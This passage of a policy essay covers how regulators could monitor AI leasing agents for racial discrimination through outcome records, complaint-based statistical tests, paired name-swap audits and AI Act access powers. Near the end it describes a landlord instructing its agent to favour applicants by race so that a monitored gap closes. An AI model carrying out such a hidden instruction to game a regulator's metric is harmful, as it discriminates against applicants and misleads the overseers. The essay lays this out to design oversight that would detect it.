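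Even with continuous access, a regulator would need to know applicants' race and wait for enough applicants to detect a gap between groups. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If a regulator tests a fair landlord's new applications every week and flags any gap so large that chance alone would produce one in only 2.5% of weeks, it has about a 73% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests limit the total risk of a false alarm however often the regulator looks, but they require stronger evidence to flag a gap.

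Regulators would also need staff to do the monitoring. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, had 30 staff for a much narrower set of risks. A sensible division of work would have vendors monitor their agents continuously and report sudden changes, while the regulator receives the standard records every month or quarter.

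### Complaints from individuals

People who deal with an agent can report problems that neither the deployer nor the regulator thought to look for. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue for systems that collect these reports about a particular AI product and analyse them together. They contrast the CFPB's complaint database with the US government's vaccine database. The CFPB passes consumers' complaints to the companies concerned, which have to respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement action that resulted from analysing the complaints together. The vaccine database is designed for such analysis, and its reports helped to show that a heart problem linked to COVID-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men.

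Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to turn complaints into a statistical test. They compare a group's share of the complaints with its share of all the people who dealt with the system. If the first is at least β times the second, and the group files at most b times as many complaints per harmful event as people do on average, then:

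group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b

Suppose Black applicants make up 20% of a landlord's applicants but 35% of those who complain, so β is 1.75. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful event as the average applicant, their rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. But if they could be filing twice as many, that minimum falls to 0.875 times the average, and the complaints don't show that they are harmed more often than average.

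The test is sequential, so the regulator can run it as each complaint arrives. When the test was applied to mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that researchers had needed. But it works only if someone knows the make-up of all applicants, which companies seldom publish. A reporting rule would make that information available.

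Complaints would help catch events like the promise that Laura Mack's landlord refused to honour, because she knew what had gone wrong. They would often miss an agent that offers some people later tours, because those people don't see what it offered others. Dai, Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not know they can complain or find it too much trouble, and that some may file false reports to manipulate the results.

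### What should happen after a flag

Outcome records can show a regulator where to look, but finding the cause requires other evidence. With an AI agent, the quickest way to get that evidence is often to rerun an application with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human letting agent who remembers the first application.

Suppose the regulator takes 1,000 applications from the logs and runs each twice, once with a typically white name and once with a typically Black one. The agent denies only the Black version in 35 cases and only the white version in five. The denial rates differ by 3 percentage points, or nearly five standard errors. If the regulator instead compared 1,000 real white applicants with 1,000 real Black applicants and found denial rates of 20% and 23%, the same gap would be only 1.6 standard errors. The paired test is more precise because the two applications in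 each pair are identical except for the name.

The regulator should test the landlord's whole system, including its instructions and outside services, not just the underlying model. It should vary addresses and writing style as well as names. It also needs the version that made the original decisions, so developers would have to keep retired versions available for testing. To test for delays and unanswered messages, the regulator would have to send enquiries to the live system. It should send only a few, because they take up landlords' time and involve some deception.

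*Article 77* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) is a useful precedent. It lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents about an AI system through the national authority that supervises AI products. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone broke the law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.

Tests can show that a name or address changes the decision, and an investigator can read logs to see what happened to real applicants. They might compare 100 conversations with rejected Black applicants to 100 with accepted white applicants who had similar finances, much as bank examiners compare loan files. They might find that the agent asked one group for extra documents or offered only the other group a chance to correct a mistake.

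A reporting rule can usually start without requiring access to the model's internal workings. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, the AI Act gives the supervising authority full access to a provider's documentation and training data where it needs them, but it allows access to source code only if the authority makes a reasoned request and two further conditions are met.

If the cause is a neutral rule, the next step is to look for an alternative that screens applicants as well with a smaller gap. Suppose the agent rejects anyone with a late payment in the past two years, and denies 20% of white applicants and 26% of Black applicants. The vendor reruns the logged applications, counting only late payments in the past year, and the denial rates fall to 18% and 21%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 3. The landlord has no record of whether the people who would now pass pay their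 rent, but it could accept some of them for a trial period to find out.

The search for alternatives matters most where the law recognises disparate impact. A regulator that rejects disparate-impact liability could leave the search voluntary and still use the tests and logs to look for unequal treatment.

### Privacy, cost, secrecy and targets

A reporting rule would create a new file showing who tried to rent where, with their finances and race. Storing race in a separate database and leaving conversations with the deployer would limit the damage from a leak. The hardest choice is whether to include a code that identifies the same applicant across landlords. With the code, a regulator could recognise that 49 denials all went to one person, and could find people whom every landlord rejects. But the code would also let anyone who obtained the file follow a person's whole search for a home.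 A cautious regulator could begin without the code and accept that it couldn't identify these cases.

Cost should be less of a problem than in mortgage lending, where small lenders do much of the work by hand. An agent's software can produce most of the record automatically, and a vendor can build the reporting system once for all its customers. If the vendor spends $300,000 a year on reporting and has 5,000 customers, the cost is $60 a year per customer. Some costs would remain, such as storing logs and correcting errors. A company that builds its own agent would have to cover all its reporting costs itself.

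The record contains version names, a code for the instructions and the facts about each applicant. None of these would let a competitor copy a vendor's product, though vendors may still object that the reports would reveal trade secrets. Landlords have a stronger objection, because detailed records could reveal their rents, vacancies and acceptance standards. That is another reason to publish only totals, and to delay them by several months.

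The objection about numerical targets is harder to answer. A landlord that knows the regulator is watching a gap might try to close it by favouring some applicants because of their race, which is itself disparate treatment. An agent could be made to do this with one sentence in its instructions, while human staff would need a policy and some training. Setting no official target would help, but companies may still treat any published figure as one.

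The other parts of the rule provide some protection. Paired tests reveal a preference in either direction, and the code for the instructions shows when someone changed them. The short records of enquiries would expose a landlord that lowered its Black denial rate by discouraging weaker Black applicants before they applied. For these safeguards to work, the regulator has to examine sudden improvements as well as large gaps. A landlord whose gap fell from 6 points to zero in a week may have fixed a fault or introduced a quota, and the instructions and paired tests would help show which.
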